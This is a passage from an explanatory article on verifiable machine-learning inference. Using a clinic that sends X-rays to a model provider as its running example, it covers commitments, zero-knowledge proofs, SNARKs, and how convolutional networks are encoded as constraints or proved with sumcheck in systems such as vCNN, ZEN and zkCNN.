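# Verifiable inference: proving that a server answers with its current model, and zero-knowledge proofs for convolutional networks

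## What does a user of a prediction service have to take on trust?

Verifiable inference methods let a user check that an answer is the output of a stated machine-learning model on the user's own input. "Inference" means running a model after its training has ended. The field is a branch of cryptography that grew out of an older problem, how to use a weak computer to check a calculation done by a strong one. Much of the early work dealt with convolutional neural networks, a common design for recognising images. A network's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are expensive to produce, and providers usually keep them secret, so users must be able to check the evidence without seeing the weights.

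Suppose that a clinic sends chest X-rays to a company that runs such a network on its own servers, and receives a short list of likely findings for each scan. In March the company tells its customers that some of the training scans were mislabeled, that one hospital has withdrawn its patients' images, and that a retrained version is now in service. The clinic keeps sending scans, but it cannot tell from the findings which weights produced them. The company may have used the retrained weights, the old ones, or a different network that costs less to run. Even if it used the retrained weights, they may no longer be the newest, because the company may have issued another correction in May that never reached the clinic.

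Test scans give the clinic only weak evidence of which model is running, because two versions of a classifier agree on most inputs and a small mismatch may come from harmless rounding differences between processors. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on hosted language models, defines "service integrity" as requiring that the served model's outputs stay within an agreed statistical distance of the contracted model's outputs, with an allowance for benign numerical noise, and that the bill match the actual usage. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a customer who sees only single outputs cannot detect a breach. A customer with a reference copy of the model can do better by comparing statistics over many outputs. The survey describes a mid-2024 audit of nine companies serving Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, in which 11 of 31 endpoints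 (the addresses to which customers send requests) gave output distributions that differed from those of Meta's own weights. The clinic has no reference copy. It can compare the service's current results with past ones and perhaps notice that something changed, but it cannot tell whether the change was the one the company announced.

### Why a provider might run another model

A provider's most obvious motive for not running its current model is to save money. A smaller network, or the same network with its weights rounded to fewer bits, needs less hardware per answer, while the customer pays the same price. Accuracy can also be a motive. A network retrained without one hospital's images has less data to learn from and may be less accurate on some scans, so a company that competes on accuracy has a reason to keep using the old weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin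 and colleagues, 2026) considers a similar conflict between an auditor who wants a fair model and a provider who puts accuracy first, though its adversary is hypothetical.

A user can also get the wrong model by accident. A company with forty servers might update only thirty-nine of them, leaving one to answer with the old model. Automatic routing can make mistakes too. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, classifiers redirect suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2, and they occasionally flag legitimate work.

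One well-documented case of apparent model substitution involves resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints of three unofficial services that claimed to pass requests on to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to specially chosen questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, what the resellers sold as Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 37%, while Gemini-2.5-flash bought from Google scored 83.82%. The accuracy gap shows that customers did not get what the resellers advertised, but it doesn't show why, and Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a finding of substitution without proving it.

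The other case involves a provider's own product, ChatGPT. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that could send individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained this in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The Decoder reported that users got no notice of the switch, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* added that even paying users could not turn it off.

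Turley also wrote that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, and OpenAI's request logs for the programming model record any rerouting. Both are useful, but they come from the company the user wants to check. A model's name doesn't guarantee which weights are running either, because the provider can reassign it. When DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, retired its V4-Flash model that September, it openly pointed the old name at the newer V4.1-Flash so that customers' software would keep working. The clinic needs an identifier that the provider cannot reassign to different weights.

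### What the network computes

A convolutional network processes a scan through a chain of layers. If X₀ is the scan, layer k computes Xₖ₊₁ = fₖ(Xₖ, Wₖ), where Wₖ contains that layer's weights, and the last layer's output is the answer.

A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For an image X with n × n pixels and a kernel W with m × m weights, Fiore (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Secure and Private Machine Learning*, writes the output as

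Y[u, v] = Σ X[u+i, v+j] · W[i, j], with i and j each running from 0 to m−1,

which gives an output grid of side n − m + 1. Take an image with rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 1), and a kernel with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The top-left output is 1·1 + 2·0 + 0·(−1) + 1·1 = 2. Sliding the kernel through the other three positions gives an output with rows (2, 4) and (−1, 1). Real layers handle many images, or channels, at once. Each output channel has a separate kernel for every input channel and sums the results.

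An activation function then acts on each number separately. The usual one, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the −1 in the example becomes 0. Pooling shrinks the grid by replacing each small block with its maximum or average. Over the whole 2 × 2 block, max pooling gives 4 and average pooling gives 1.75. After several rounds of these steps, the network applies fully connected layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The final numbers are scores, one for each possible finding.

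Almost all the arithmetic is in the convolutions and fully connected layers, which consist of multiplications and additions. ReLU and max pooling need comparisons, which the proof systems handle less easily. The networks are also large; VGG16, an image classifier used throughout this literature, has about 500 megabytes of parameters by Fiore's count.

### Commitments

A commitment is a short published value that, unlike a model name, fixes the model's weights W without revealing them. The provider picks a random number r, computes C = Com(W; r), and publishes C. It can later open the commitment by showing W and r, so that anyone can recompute C and compare. The commitment must be *binding*, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different sets of weights that open the same C, and *hiding*, meaning that C reveals nothing about W. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that passes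 an audit and then deploys its model. The commitment stops the insurer from switching to another model afterwards.

Providers can build a commitment from a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string and for which nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same string. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes using a published hash of the parameters as the commitment. A bare hash is binding but doesn't fully hide the weights, because anyone with a candidate copy, such as a leaked file, can hash it and see whether it matches. The random number r prevents this check. However, if the provider commits to the same old weights twice with fresh randomness, it gets two different values of C, so outsiders, including a clinic waiting for a correction, cannot tell that nothing changed.

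### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening the commitment would reveal the weights, so the provider needs a zero-knowledge proof, which can prove something about W without opening the commitment. In such a proof, a prover uses a secret, called the witness, to convince a verifier that a public statement is true, and the verifier learns nothing else. In the clinic's case, the company is the prover and the weights are the witness.

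Three properties define such a proof. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol. *Soundness* means that a cheating prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted. *Zero knowledge* means that the exchange leaks nothing about the witness, here the model's weights, beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers make this last property precise with a simulator, a procedure that produces convincing transcripts without having the witness. If a simulator can produce the same kind of transcript without the weights, the transcript cannot contain information about them.

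Plain soundness is not quite enough for committed models. With some commitment schemes, every C could in principle open to any set of weights, given the right r, and binding holds only because nobody can find that r in practice. The statement "there exist weights that open C and give this answer" may then be true of every answer, so proving it is worthless. The clinic therefore needs *knowledge soundness*, which *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing* (Balbás, Fiore and colleagues, 2023) informally defines as the guarantee that any prover who produces a valid proof must know a valid witness.

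A small example shows where soundness comes from. A provider has committed to three secret polynomials f, g and h, where f and g each have degree below a million, and claims that h = f · g. Arithmetic is in a finite field, the integers modulo a prime near 2¹²⁸. The verifier sends the provider a random field element t. The provider returns f(t), g(t) and h(t) with evidence that these are values of the committed polynomials, and the verifier checks that h(t) = f(t) · g(t). If the claim is false, h − f · g is a nonzero polynomial of degree below two million (the commitment scheme also caps the degree of h), so it is zero at fewer than two million points. The chance that t is one of them is under 2⁻¹⁰⁷. The three returned values leak a little about the polynomials, so a zero-knowledge version masks them with extra random terms.

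The check works only if the provider commits to h before learning t. A provider who knew t in advance could commit to any h with the right value at t and would pass every time. Balbás and colleagues attach the same condition to the short "fingerprints" of data in their protocols, which are sound only if the prover chooses the data before seeing the randomness.

### SNARKs and the Fiat–Shamir method

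A conversation of this kind is awkward for a busy service. The verifier has to be online, and the transcript proves nothing to anyone else, since an outsider cannot know whether the two parties agreed on t beforehand. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a remedy in 1986 for any protocol in which the verifier sends only random numbers. The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing the public statement together with all its messages so far. In the example, t becomes the hash of the statement and the three commitments. If the provider alters h, the commitment to h changes, and so does the hash, which gives a new t that the provider could not have predicted. The verifier recomputes the hash and checks that the provider used it. A single message now replaces the conversation, and a clinic, an auditor or a court can check it years later.

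In a live exchange, a cheater gets one try before the verifier notices. With this method, a prover works alone and can try different values of h until a convenient t turns up. The error per try must therefore be small enough that cheating is still unlikely to succeed after an enormous number of tries. With a bound of 2⁻¹⁰⁷, even 2⁸⁰ attempts leave a chance of success of about one in a hundred million. The usual security argument also depends on treating the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash is. Cryptographers widely accept this idealisation, and most of the systems for neural networks rely on it.

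The result, if it is also short, is a SNARK, a "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". *Succinct* means that the proof is far smaller than the witness. In Balbás and colleagues' definition, the communication grows only as a power of the logarithm of the witness's size. *Non-interactive* means that the proof is a single message. An *argument* is a proof that is sound against provers with realistic computing power, but not against provers with unlimited power. *Of knowledge* means that it has knowledge soundness. A SNARK that is also zero-knowledge is called a zkSNARK.

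Many SNARKs also require a setup, in which somebody generates public parameters from secret random numbers and must then destroy those numbers. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs, so the clinic would have to trust whoever ran the setup. According to Wang, the SNARK system Groth16 needs a new setup for every computation, while the later PLONK can reuse one setup for all of them.

### The statement to be proved, and three it leaves open

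For the clinic, all this comes down to one relation, which divides into a public part and a secret part:

- Public: the architecture A (which layers, in which order and of what size), the input x, the output y and the commitment C.
- Secret: the weights W, along with the randomness r used to commit to them.
- Claim: C commits to W, and y = A(W, x).

This can be written compactly as the relation (A, x, y, C; W), with the secret after the semicolon. Fiore describes three steps. The company publishes C once. For each scan x, it returns y with a proof that the claim holds. The clinic then checks the proof using x, y and C. Turning A into equations over a finite field, so that a proof system can handle it, is a substantial separate task.

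Suppose the company commits to W but answers with other weights W′. To get a proof accepted against C, it must either prove a false statement, which soundness rules out, or find randomness that also opens C to W′, which binding rules out. Fiore therefore derives the integrity of the answer from soundness and binding, and the secrecy of the weights from zero knowledge and hiding. The company sees the clinic's scans, because x is public to both parties, and hiding the scans from the company would require different tools. The answers also reveal something about the model, with or without a proof.

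Zhou and colleagues surveyed cryptographic and hardware protections against a dishonest provider and found that none of them works without the provider's cooperation. A customer such as the clinic therefore has to secure that cooperation by contract or rely on a regulator to require it.

Even with full cooperation, a valid proof shows only that the answer came from the committed model. It doesn't show that this model is the latest one, because the relation contains a single commitment C and no date. If the clinic still holds the commitment from before March, the company can answer from the old weights and every proof will pass. The clinic needs a way to learn which C is current, such as a public log of versions.

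The relation also doesn't include training data. Whether the model still depends on the withdrawn hospital's images is determined by how the company produced W. A proof of unlearning, which concerns the removal of records from a model, is a separate proof of a different statement.

A proof of inference does not show that the model is good. A sound proof can accompany a wrong diagnosis, since y = A(W, x) holds for bad weights as well as for good ones. Auditors can certify accuracy or fairness against the same commitment, although Luck and colleagues show that a model can pass such an audit and still fail on fresh data. Fiore lists fairness among the benefits of proofs of inference, but he means that the provider treats all customers by the same rule, and he assumes that the model is already trustworthy.

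Because these claims are proved separately, a company could mislead the clinic without forging anything. It could hold a valid accuracy certificate for the retrained model and valid proof that the hospital's images were removed from it, while sending the clinic valid proofs of inference for the old model. The clinic could detect this only by comparing the commitments in the three documents.

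## How does a convolutional network become equations a proof can check?

The company that serves the clinic wants to prove the claim y = A(W, x), but proof systems accept only equations made of additions and multiplications in a finite field, so the whole network has to be rewritten as a list of such equations. The length of the list largely determines how long each proof takes, and a direct rewriting of an image classifier produces many millions of equations. Two early systems, vCNN from 2020 and ZEN from 2021, shorten the list in different ways.

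### Whole numbers instead of real ones

Trained weights are usually floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds after every operation. The result depends on the order of the operations, so two honest machines can disagree in the last digit, but the equations in a proof must hold exactly. Soundness also requires a finite field, because the verifier's random point has to come from a finite set. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) uses quantised networks because, although equations could reproduce floating-point rounding step by step, it reports that this would take an extremely large amount of computation.

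Quantisation replaces each real weight by a small integer. In Kang and colleagues' version, a weight w becomes an 8-bit integer w_quant, for instance between 0 and 255, and

w = (w_quant − z) · s.

The zero point z is the integer that stands for 0, and the scale s is the size of one step. The weights in a layer often share the same z and s. If z = 128 and s = 0.05, a weight of 0.3 is six steps above zero and becomes 134, which converts back to exactly 0.3. A weight of −0.42 is 8.4 steps below zero, so it rounds to 120 and converts back to −0.40. The company commits to the integers, so its proofs are about the rounded network, and it must send the clinic that network's answers.

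A finite field has no negative numbers, so −8 is stored as p − 8, where p is the prime number that defines the field. Adding 8 to it gives p, which equals 0 in the field. By convention, programmers read the upper half of the field as negative. *Bionetta* (2025), a technical report on a proof system light enough for phones, gives an example modulo 9,967. To multiply 0.2 by −0.3, it scales both numbers by 32 and rounds them to 6 and −10, storing −10 as 9,957. Their product in the field is 9,907, which represents −60. Dividing −60 by 32² gives about −0.059, while the exact answer is −0.06.

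One multiplication raises the scale from 32 to 32², and it grows again at every layer. Real systems use primes of about 254 bits, but a deep network would still overflow them. According to *Bionetta*, the older tool keras2circom never solved this problem, so in a 30-layer network it can scale the weights by a factor of only about 340, which drastically reduces precision.

Other systems shrink the numbers after each layer, which requires division with rounding, but division in a finite field doesn't round. Modulo 17, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 9, because 2 · 9 = 18 ≡ 1. Dividing 7 by 2 therefore gives 63 ≡ 12, whereas a quantised network needs 3.5 rounded down to 3. Kang and colleagues replace the scale by a fraction a/b, so that only the division by b needs a special equation and the rest is ordinary field arithmetic.

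### Rank-1 constraints

The standard format for the equations is the rank-1 constraint. The prover collects every number in the computation into one long vector v, which contains the constant 1, the inputs, the weights, all intermediate results and the outputs. Each constraint then has the form

(ℓ · v) × (r · v) = (o · v),

where ℓ, r and o are public lists of coefficients. In words, one weighted sum of the values times another weighted sum equals a third.

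*Bionetta* illustrates this with y = x₁³ + x₂². Three constraints are enough: t₁ = x₁ · x₁, t₂ = t₁ · x₁, and y − t₂ = x₂ · x₂. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the prover fills in t₁ = 4, t₂ = 8 and y = 17, and all three constraints hold. Each product of two values from v needs its own constraint, but additions and multiplications by public constants don't, because they fit inside a weighted sum.

According to *ZENO* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), proving time grows in proportion to the number of constraints and secret values, while the finished proof can stay at 192 bytes and takes a few milliseconds to check. The provider therefore does nearly all of the computation.

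The count depends heavily on what is secret. By Feng and colleagues' reckoning, a sum of n products needs n + 1 constraints if both the weights and the data are secret, and a single constraint if either is public. *Bionetta* takes full advantage of this by writing public weights into the constraints as constants, which makes every convolution free. The clinic's provider cannot do that, since its weights are secret. (A provider with public weights would pay in another way, because each retrained model would need new constraints and a new setup.)

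The first layer would need fewer constraints if the scan's pixels, which the clinic and the company both know, served as coefficients. But each new scan would then change the constraints, and Groth16 would need a new setup for each one. Later layers don't allow this saving, because their inputs are intermediate results, which must stay secret to avoid leaking information about the weights. It is therefore safest to assume that every multiplication needs one constraint.

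### One convolution, multiplied out

The image from the clinic's earlier example has rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 1). Convolving it with a kernel whose rows are (1, 0) and (2, 1) gives an output with rows (2, 7) and (5, 4). The 7, for example, is 2·1 + 0·0 + 1·2 + 3·1.

Each of the four outputs takes four multiplications, so the whole convolution takes 16. The multiplications by zero count too, because constraints that skipped them would reveal where the secret kernel has zeros. The final addition for each output fits into the constraint for its last product, so 16 constraints are enough.

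A convolution of an n × n image with an m × m kernel needs (n − m + 1)² · m² constraints, which is close to n² · m² when the kernel is small. A 224 × 224 image with a 3 × 3 kernel needs 443,556 constraints for just one input channel and one output channel.

### vCNN: a convolution as one polynomial product

Seunghwa Lee and three colleagues published vCNN in 2020. Their main idea was to turn a convolution, which is a long sum of products, into a single product of two sums.

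To see how this works, number the pixels of the image from 0 to 8, row by row, and use them as the coefficients of a polynomial in a variable T:

X(T) = 1 + 2T + T⁴ + 3T⁵ + 2T⁶ + T⁷ + T⁸.

Do the same with the kernel, but in reverse order and with the same row spacing as the image, so that the last weight comes first:

K(T) = 1 + 2T + T⁴.

Multiplying the two gives

X(T) · K(T) = 1 + 4T + 4T² + **2**T⁴ + **7**T⁵ + 8T⁶ + **5**T⁷ + **4**T⁸ + 5T⁹ + 2T¹⁰ + T¹¹ + T¹².

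The four outputs of the convolution are the coefficients of T⁴, T⁵, T⁷ and T⁸. Multiplying polynomials adds exponents, and reversing the kernel makes each weight's exponent fall as its pixel's exponent rises, so the four products that belong to one output all have the same power of T. The next layer doesn't use the other coefficients.

The prover must now show only that one polynomial is the product of two others. The product has 13 coefficients, so its values at 13 points determine it. Evaluating a polynomial at a public point adds no constraints, because the value is a weighted sum of the coefficients. Thirteen rank-1 constraints, one for the multiplication at each point, would therefore replace the original 16. In general the product has n² + (m − 1)(n + 1) coefficients. For the 224 × 224 image, this gives 50,626 constraints instead of 443,556.

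vCNN itself uses a quadratic polynomial program, a format in which each value in a constraint can be a whole polynomial, so that one equation states the entire product. The work still grows with the number of coefficients. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *pvCNN*, give the proving time for one convolution as proportional to n² + m², against n² · m² for the direct method. The gain can never exceed m², however, and many image classifiers use 3 × 3 kernels, which limits it to a factor of nine.

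### Why ReLU needs bits

For each ReLU, the prover has to show whether a number is positive or negative. No short equation in a finite field of size p does this, because −1 is the same element as the large number p − 1. The usual solution is to write the number in binary.

Suppose that x lies between −128 and 127. The prover adds 128 and supplies eight bits b₀ to b₇ such that

x + 128 = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 128b₇.

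The top bit b₇ of x + 128 is 1 exactly when x is zero or positive, so the output of ReLU is b₇ · x. For x = 7, the sum is 135, or 10000111 in binary, and the output is 7. For x = −1, the sum is 127, or 01111111, and the output is 0.

The proof must also force each bᵢ to be a bit, with the constraint bᵢ · (1 − bᵢ) = 0. Otherwise a cheating prover with x = −1 could set b₇ = 1, b₀ = −1 and the rest to zero. The weighted sum would still be 128 − 1 = 127, and the negative number would pass through ReLU unchanged.

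An 8-bit value thus takes ten constraints (eight bit checks, one sum and one final product), and a 16-bit value takes eighteen. Substituting the sum into the other constraints saves one, leaving nine and seventeen, which matches *Bionetta*'s formula of b + 1 constraints for b bits. Short decompositions are safe as long as the values in an honest computation always fit, because a number outside the range has no valid decomposition into that many bits and the prover cannot complete the proof.

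In practice the numbers are wider than 8 bits. The product of two 8-bit numbers needs 16 bits, and a sum of 1,024 such products needs 26. Some circuits split the entire field element into bits. Feng and colleagues describe a ReLU that checks the top bit of 254, and *Bionetta* estimates that 1,000 such ReLUs need roughly 260,000 constraints. Once a number is split into bits, dropping the lowest k of them divides it by 2ᵏ and rounds it down. *Bionetta* rescales its layers this way without adding constraints.

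Max pooling has the same difficulty. The larger of a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), so a 2 × 2 block needs three comparisons, each with its own bits. Average pooling is easier, because the sum adds no constraints and only the division remains. Feng and colleagues support average pooling both because it is easier and because ZEN had already done so.

### Joining the two kinds of proof

vCNN's polynomial format is no help with bits. ReLU acts on each output separately, whereas multiplying polynomials mixes their coefficients. The square of 2 + 7T is 4 + 28T + 49T², for example, so squaring the polynomial doesn't square each coefficient in place. A bit check has to apply to one number at a time.

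vCNN therefore makes two kinds of proof. As Balbás and colleagues describe it, the convolutions use quadratic polynomial programs, while ReLU and pooling use quadratic arithmetic programs, a polynomial encoding of ordinary rank-1 constraints. This split creates an opening for fraud. The company could prove a correct convolution with outputs 2, 7, 5 and 4, then prove a correct ReLU on four entirely different numbers.

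A technique called commit-and-prove links the two proofs. The prover commits to the four outputs, producing a short value c. The convolution proof shows that the numbers committed in c are the convolution's outputs, and the ReLU proof shows that its inputs are the numbers committed in c. Both proofs must use the same four numbers because the commitment is binding. The commitment is also hiding, so the clinic never sees those numbers. The prover repeats this at each boundary between the two formats.

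To see what vCNN's method gains, suppose that a realistic layer has 64 input channels, 64 output channels, 3 × 3 kernels and 32 × 32 outputs, computed from 34 × 34 inputs that include a border of zeros. The counts follow from the formulas above.

| Part of the layer | Approximate constraints |
|---|---|
| Convolution, each product separately | 37.7 million |
| Convolution as polynomial products | 5.0 million |
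| ReLU on 26-bit values | 1.8 million |
| ReLU on all 254 bits | 16.7 million |

If the equations encode the convolution as direct multiplication, it accounts for most of the proving work. If they use polynomial products instead, a ReLU that decomposes the whole field element into bits takes three times as much work as the convolution before it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) still singled out these non-linear layers when they criticised the overhead of existing schemes. Many later systems replace the bit decomposition with lookup arguments, which check a value against a fixed table.

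### ZEN: quantisation designed for constraints

ZEN, which Boyuan Feng and four colleagues published in 2021, keeps the rank-1 format but changes the arithmetic expressed in it. According to Balbás and colleagues, its quantisation mechanism significantly reduces the number of constraints, which makes proofs faster. The possible reductions are in sign tests, divisions and the large unused space in each field element.

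The quantisation formula shows how to avoid the first two. Let a layer's inputs xᵢ have zero point z_x and its weights wᵢ have zero point z_w. One output depends on the sum of (xᵢ − z_x)(wᵢ − z_w), which may be negative. Multiplying out n such terms and collecting the ones with plus and minus signs gives P − N, where

P = Σ xᵢwᵢ + n · z_x · z_w and N = z_w · Σ xᵢ + z_x · Σ wᵢ.

Neither P nor N can be negative. To rescale the result by a/b and add the output's zero point z_y, the network computes y = z_y + a(P − N)/b, rounded down. The prover does the division outside the proof and supplies the remainder r. The constraint is then

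a · P + b · z_y = a · N + b · y + r, with r between 0 and b − 1.

Both sides are nonnegative integers far smaller than p, so if they are equal in the field, they are equal as integers. The prover doesn't have to test the sign of P − N, and multiplication by a public constant replaces the division. The prover still has to do the comparison for ReLU and show that r and y lie in their proper ranges, which takes k bits for r if b = 2ᵏ, plus eight for an 8-bit y.

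For example, let the inputs be 10 and 6, the weights 11 and 13, and both zero points 8. The true sum is 2·3 + (−2)·5 = −4, with P = 316 and N = 320. If a/b = 1/8 and z_y = 10, the output is 9 and the remainder is 4, and both sides of the constraint equal 396. A prover who claimed an output of 10 would need a remainder of −4, which has no three-bit decomposition.

ZEN's other saving, *stranded encoding*, packs several small numbers into one field element. In decimal, for example, we can compute 2 · 4 and 3 · 5 with one multiplication by packing the first factors, 2 and 3, into 302 and the second factors, 4 and 5, into 50,004. Their product is 15,101,208, or 15 | 10 | 12 | 08 in groups of two digits. The last group is 2 · 4, the first is 3 · 5, and the middle two are unwanted cross-products. Adding packed products adds each group separately, so one series of multiplications yields two dot products,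 as long as no group overflows into the next.

The cross-products take up space, which is one reason a 254-bit element holds fewer results than its size suggests. Feng and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ZEN, put the maximum saving at a factor of four for 8-bit numbers, and unpacking at 632 constraints. If each group of four dot products must be unpacked this way, four dot products of length n need 4n constraints separately and n + 632 when packed, so packing saves constraints only when n is more than about 210. A 3 × 3 kernel on a single channel has nine terms, so packing would raise the count from 36 to 641. With 64 channels the kernel has 576 terms, and packing would nearly halve the count. Weng and colleagues likewise remark that ZEN's method may not be effective for small filters.

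Accounts differ on what ZEN keeps secret. Weng and colleagues say that it hides the test data and requires the prover and verifier to share the model. Feng and colleagues describe a ZEN scheme that hides the weights and proves their accuracy on a public dataset. This scheme is closer to what the clinic's provider would need.

### Later work, and the limit of the early systems

Other researchers have made it faster to prove the matrix products to which a convolution can be reduced. Weng and colleagues' pvCNN uses whole matrices instead of numbers in a constraint, so a batch of convolutions needs only one multiplication. It proves large matrix products 13.9 times faster than the ordinary encoding does. But that one multiplication is large, and by their formulas the proving time grows about as fast as vCNN's when the kernel is no bigger than the image. *ValidCNN* (2024) adapts Rūsiņš Freivalds's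 test, which checks a claimed matrix product by multiplying both sides by a random vector instead of recomputing the product. The paper reports proofs 12 times faster than ZEN's and 195 times faster than vCNN's. *zkVC* (2025) combines a polynomial encoding of matrix multiplication with other savings and reports a speed-up of more than 12 times over earlier methods.

The timings of the original systems are now mainly of historical interest. Kang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that earlier work had been limited to "toy datasets" such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs). Feng and colleagues report that a popular general-purpose framework took hundreds of seconds to prove one run of LeNet, a small early network, on a single face image. Running the network without a proof took less than a tenth of a second.

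The limit is clearest in comparison with *zkCNN* (2021), which proves convolutions by a different method called sumcheck. zkCNN needed 88.3 seconds for a version of VGG16 with 15 million parameters. The paper reports a measured 213-fold speedup over ZEN on LeNet-5 and an estimated 1,264-fold speedup over vCNN. If the second figure refers to the same VGG16 network, vCNN would have needed about 31 hours.

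## How does zkCNN prove a convolution?

vCNN and ZEN write a network as a list of constraints and then shorten the list. zkCNN, which Tianyi Liu, Xiang Xie and Yupeng Zhang published in 2021, avoids most of the list. It treats each layer as one very long sum and proves the sum with sumcheck, a protocol that Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an overview of the field, lists sumcheck among the three building blocks that dominate proofs of neural networks today.

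### Multilinear extensions

The first output in the earlier 3 × 3 example was 2. It came from the image patch (1, 2, 0, 1) and the kernel (1, 0, 2, 1), both read row by row. Label the four positions with two bits, b₁ for the row and b₂ for the column, so that the patch has the value 1 at 00, 2 at 01, 0 at 10 and 1 at 11. Two short formulas reproduce the patch and the kernel:

X(b₁, b₂) = 1 + b₂ − b₁ and W(b₁, b₂) = 1 + b₁ − b₂.

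The formulas also accept numbers other than bits. At the point (3, 5), where there is no pixel, X is 3 and W is −1. X is the *multilinear extension* of the patch, which means the only polynomial that matches the patch at all four bit positions and has no variable raised to a power above one. Every list of 2^ℓ numbers has exactly one such extension, in ℓ variables. Balbás and colleagues give the general formula, in which b runs over all the bit positions:

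f(x) = Σ f(b) · Π ((1 − xᵢ)(1 − bᵢ) + xᵢbᵢ).

Each value of the extension is a weighted sum of the entries in the original list. At (3, 5) the weights are 8, −10, −12 and 15, so the value is 8·1 − 10·2 − 12·0 + 15·1 = 3.

The value of an extension at a random point is a fingerprint of the whole list. If two lists differ in even one entry, their extensions agree at a random point with probability at most ℓ/p, where ℓ is the number of variables and p is the prime that defines the field. With two variables and p = 97, the bound is 2/97. zkCNN uses a prime of about 256 bits, which makes the probability negligible.

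### Sumcheck on four terms

The provider claims that X · W sums to 2 over the four possible values of the bits (b₁, b₂). Multiplying the formulas for X and W gives h(b₁, b₂) = 1 − (b₁ − b₂)². The verifier could add four terms itself, but a real layer has millions and the weights are secret, so the protocol removes one variable at a time. All arithmetic below is modulo 97, where −11 equals 86.

1. The prover replaces b₁ by an unknown t, adds up over b₂ and sends g₁(t) = 1 + 2t − 2t². The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 + 1 = 2, as claimed, and replies with a random challenge, say 3. Since g₁(3) = −11, the new claim is that h(3, 0) + h(3, 1) = −11.
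2. The prover sends g₂(t) = h(3, t) = 1 − (3 − t)². The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = −8 − 3 = −11 and replies with a second challenge, say 5. The claim is now that h(3, 5) = −3.
3. The verifier obtains X(3, 5) = 3 and W(3, 5) = −1, multiplies them and gets −3, so it accepts.

A sum over 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so a million terms need 20. In each round, the prover sends one quadratic polynomial, which can be specified with three numbers.

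Now suppose the prover claims a sum of 3. The correct polynomial g₁ would fail the first check, so the prover must send a different one, such as 1 + 3t − 2t², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. At the challenge 3, this polynomial gives −8 but g₁ gives −11, so the prover enters the second round with another false claim. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the claim would be false for at least 95 of the 97 possible challenges. The second round works the same way. Unless one of the challenges is a point where the prover's polynomial agrees with the correct one, the last check fails, because X(3, 5) · W(3, 5) is −3 whatever the prover sent.

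A cheating prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 4/97, or about 4%. In general, the chance is at most tℓ/p for a polynomial in ℓ variables with degree at most t in each. With 20 variables, degree two and a 256-bit prime, it is below 2⁻²⁴⁰. ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR*, an explanatory note by a blockchain company, points out that systems using small primes such as 2³¹ − 1 must draw their challenges from a larger field to keep this chance small.

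As in the earlier polynomial check, the prover must send its polynomial before it learns the challenge. A prover who knew that the first challenge would be 3 could send g₁(t) + 58(t − 3) instead of the honest polynomial g₁(t). The values of this false polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 3 modulo 97, and it agrees with g₁ at t = 3.

An honest prover needs little work. Li, Liang and Dong describe the usual method in *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*. The prover keeps one table for each factor and halves it after every round. Each new entry is (1 − r) times an old entry with b₁ = 0 plus r times the matching entry with b₁ = 1. With r = 3, the patch (1, 2, 0, 1) shrinks to (−2, −1) and the kernel (1, 0, 2, 1) to (4, 3). The products −8 and −3 add up to −11, as required. The second challenge reduces the tables to the single numbers 3 and −1. Because the tables halve each time, all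 the rounds together take only about twice as much work as the first. Li and colleagues count about 6N multiplications and as many additions for a sum of N products.

### From one output to a whole layer

A layer has thousands of outputs, and running a separate sumcheck for each would be wasteful, so the verifier takes a fingerprint of the entire output. The four outputs in the example are 2, 7, 5 and 4, so their fingerprint at (3, 5) is 8·2 − 10·7 − 12·5 + 15·4 = −54. Any error in the outputs would almost certainly change the fingerprint at a random point, so one sumcheck on the fingerprint is enough to check all the outputs.

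Matrix multiplication shows how much this saves. In 2013 Justin Thaler applied sumcheck to a product C = A · B of two n × n matrices. The verifier picks random points r₁ and r₂, one for the rows and one for the columns, and the prover shows that

C(r₁, r₂) = Σ A(r₁, y) · B(y, r₂),

where y runs over the n inner positions. The schoolbook method of computing C takes n³ multiplications. The sum has only n terms, and the prover's main job is to build the two tables that go into it, which takes about n² steps. For n = 1,000 that means a few million steps to prove a result that took a billion to compute.

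### The GKR protocol

One sumcheck covers one layer. To link many layers, zkCNN follows the GKR protocol, which Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2008. GKR starts from the output and works back to the input.

In its original form, the protocol describes each layer as a set of gates that add or multiply two values from the layer before. If V holds a layer's values and V′ those of the layer before, then

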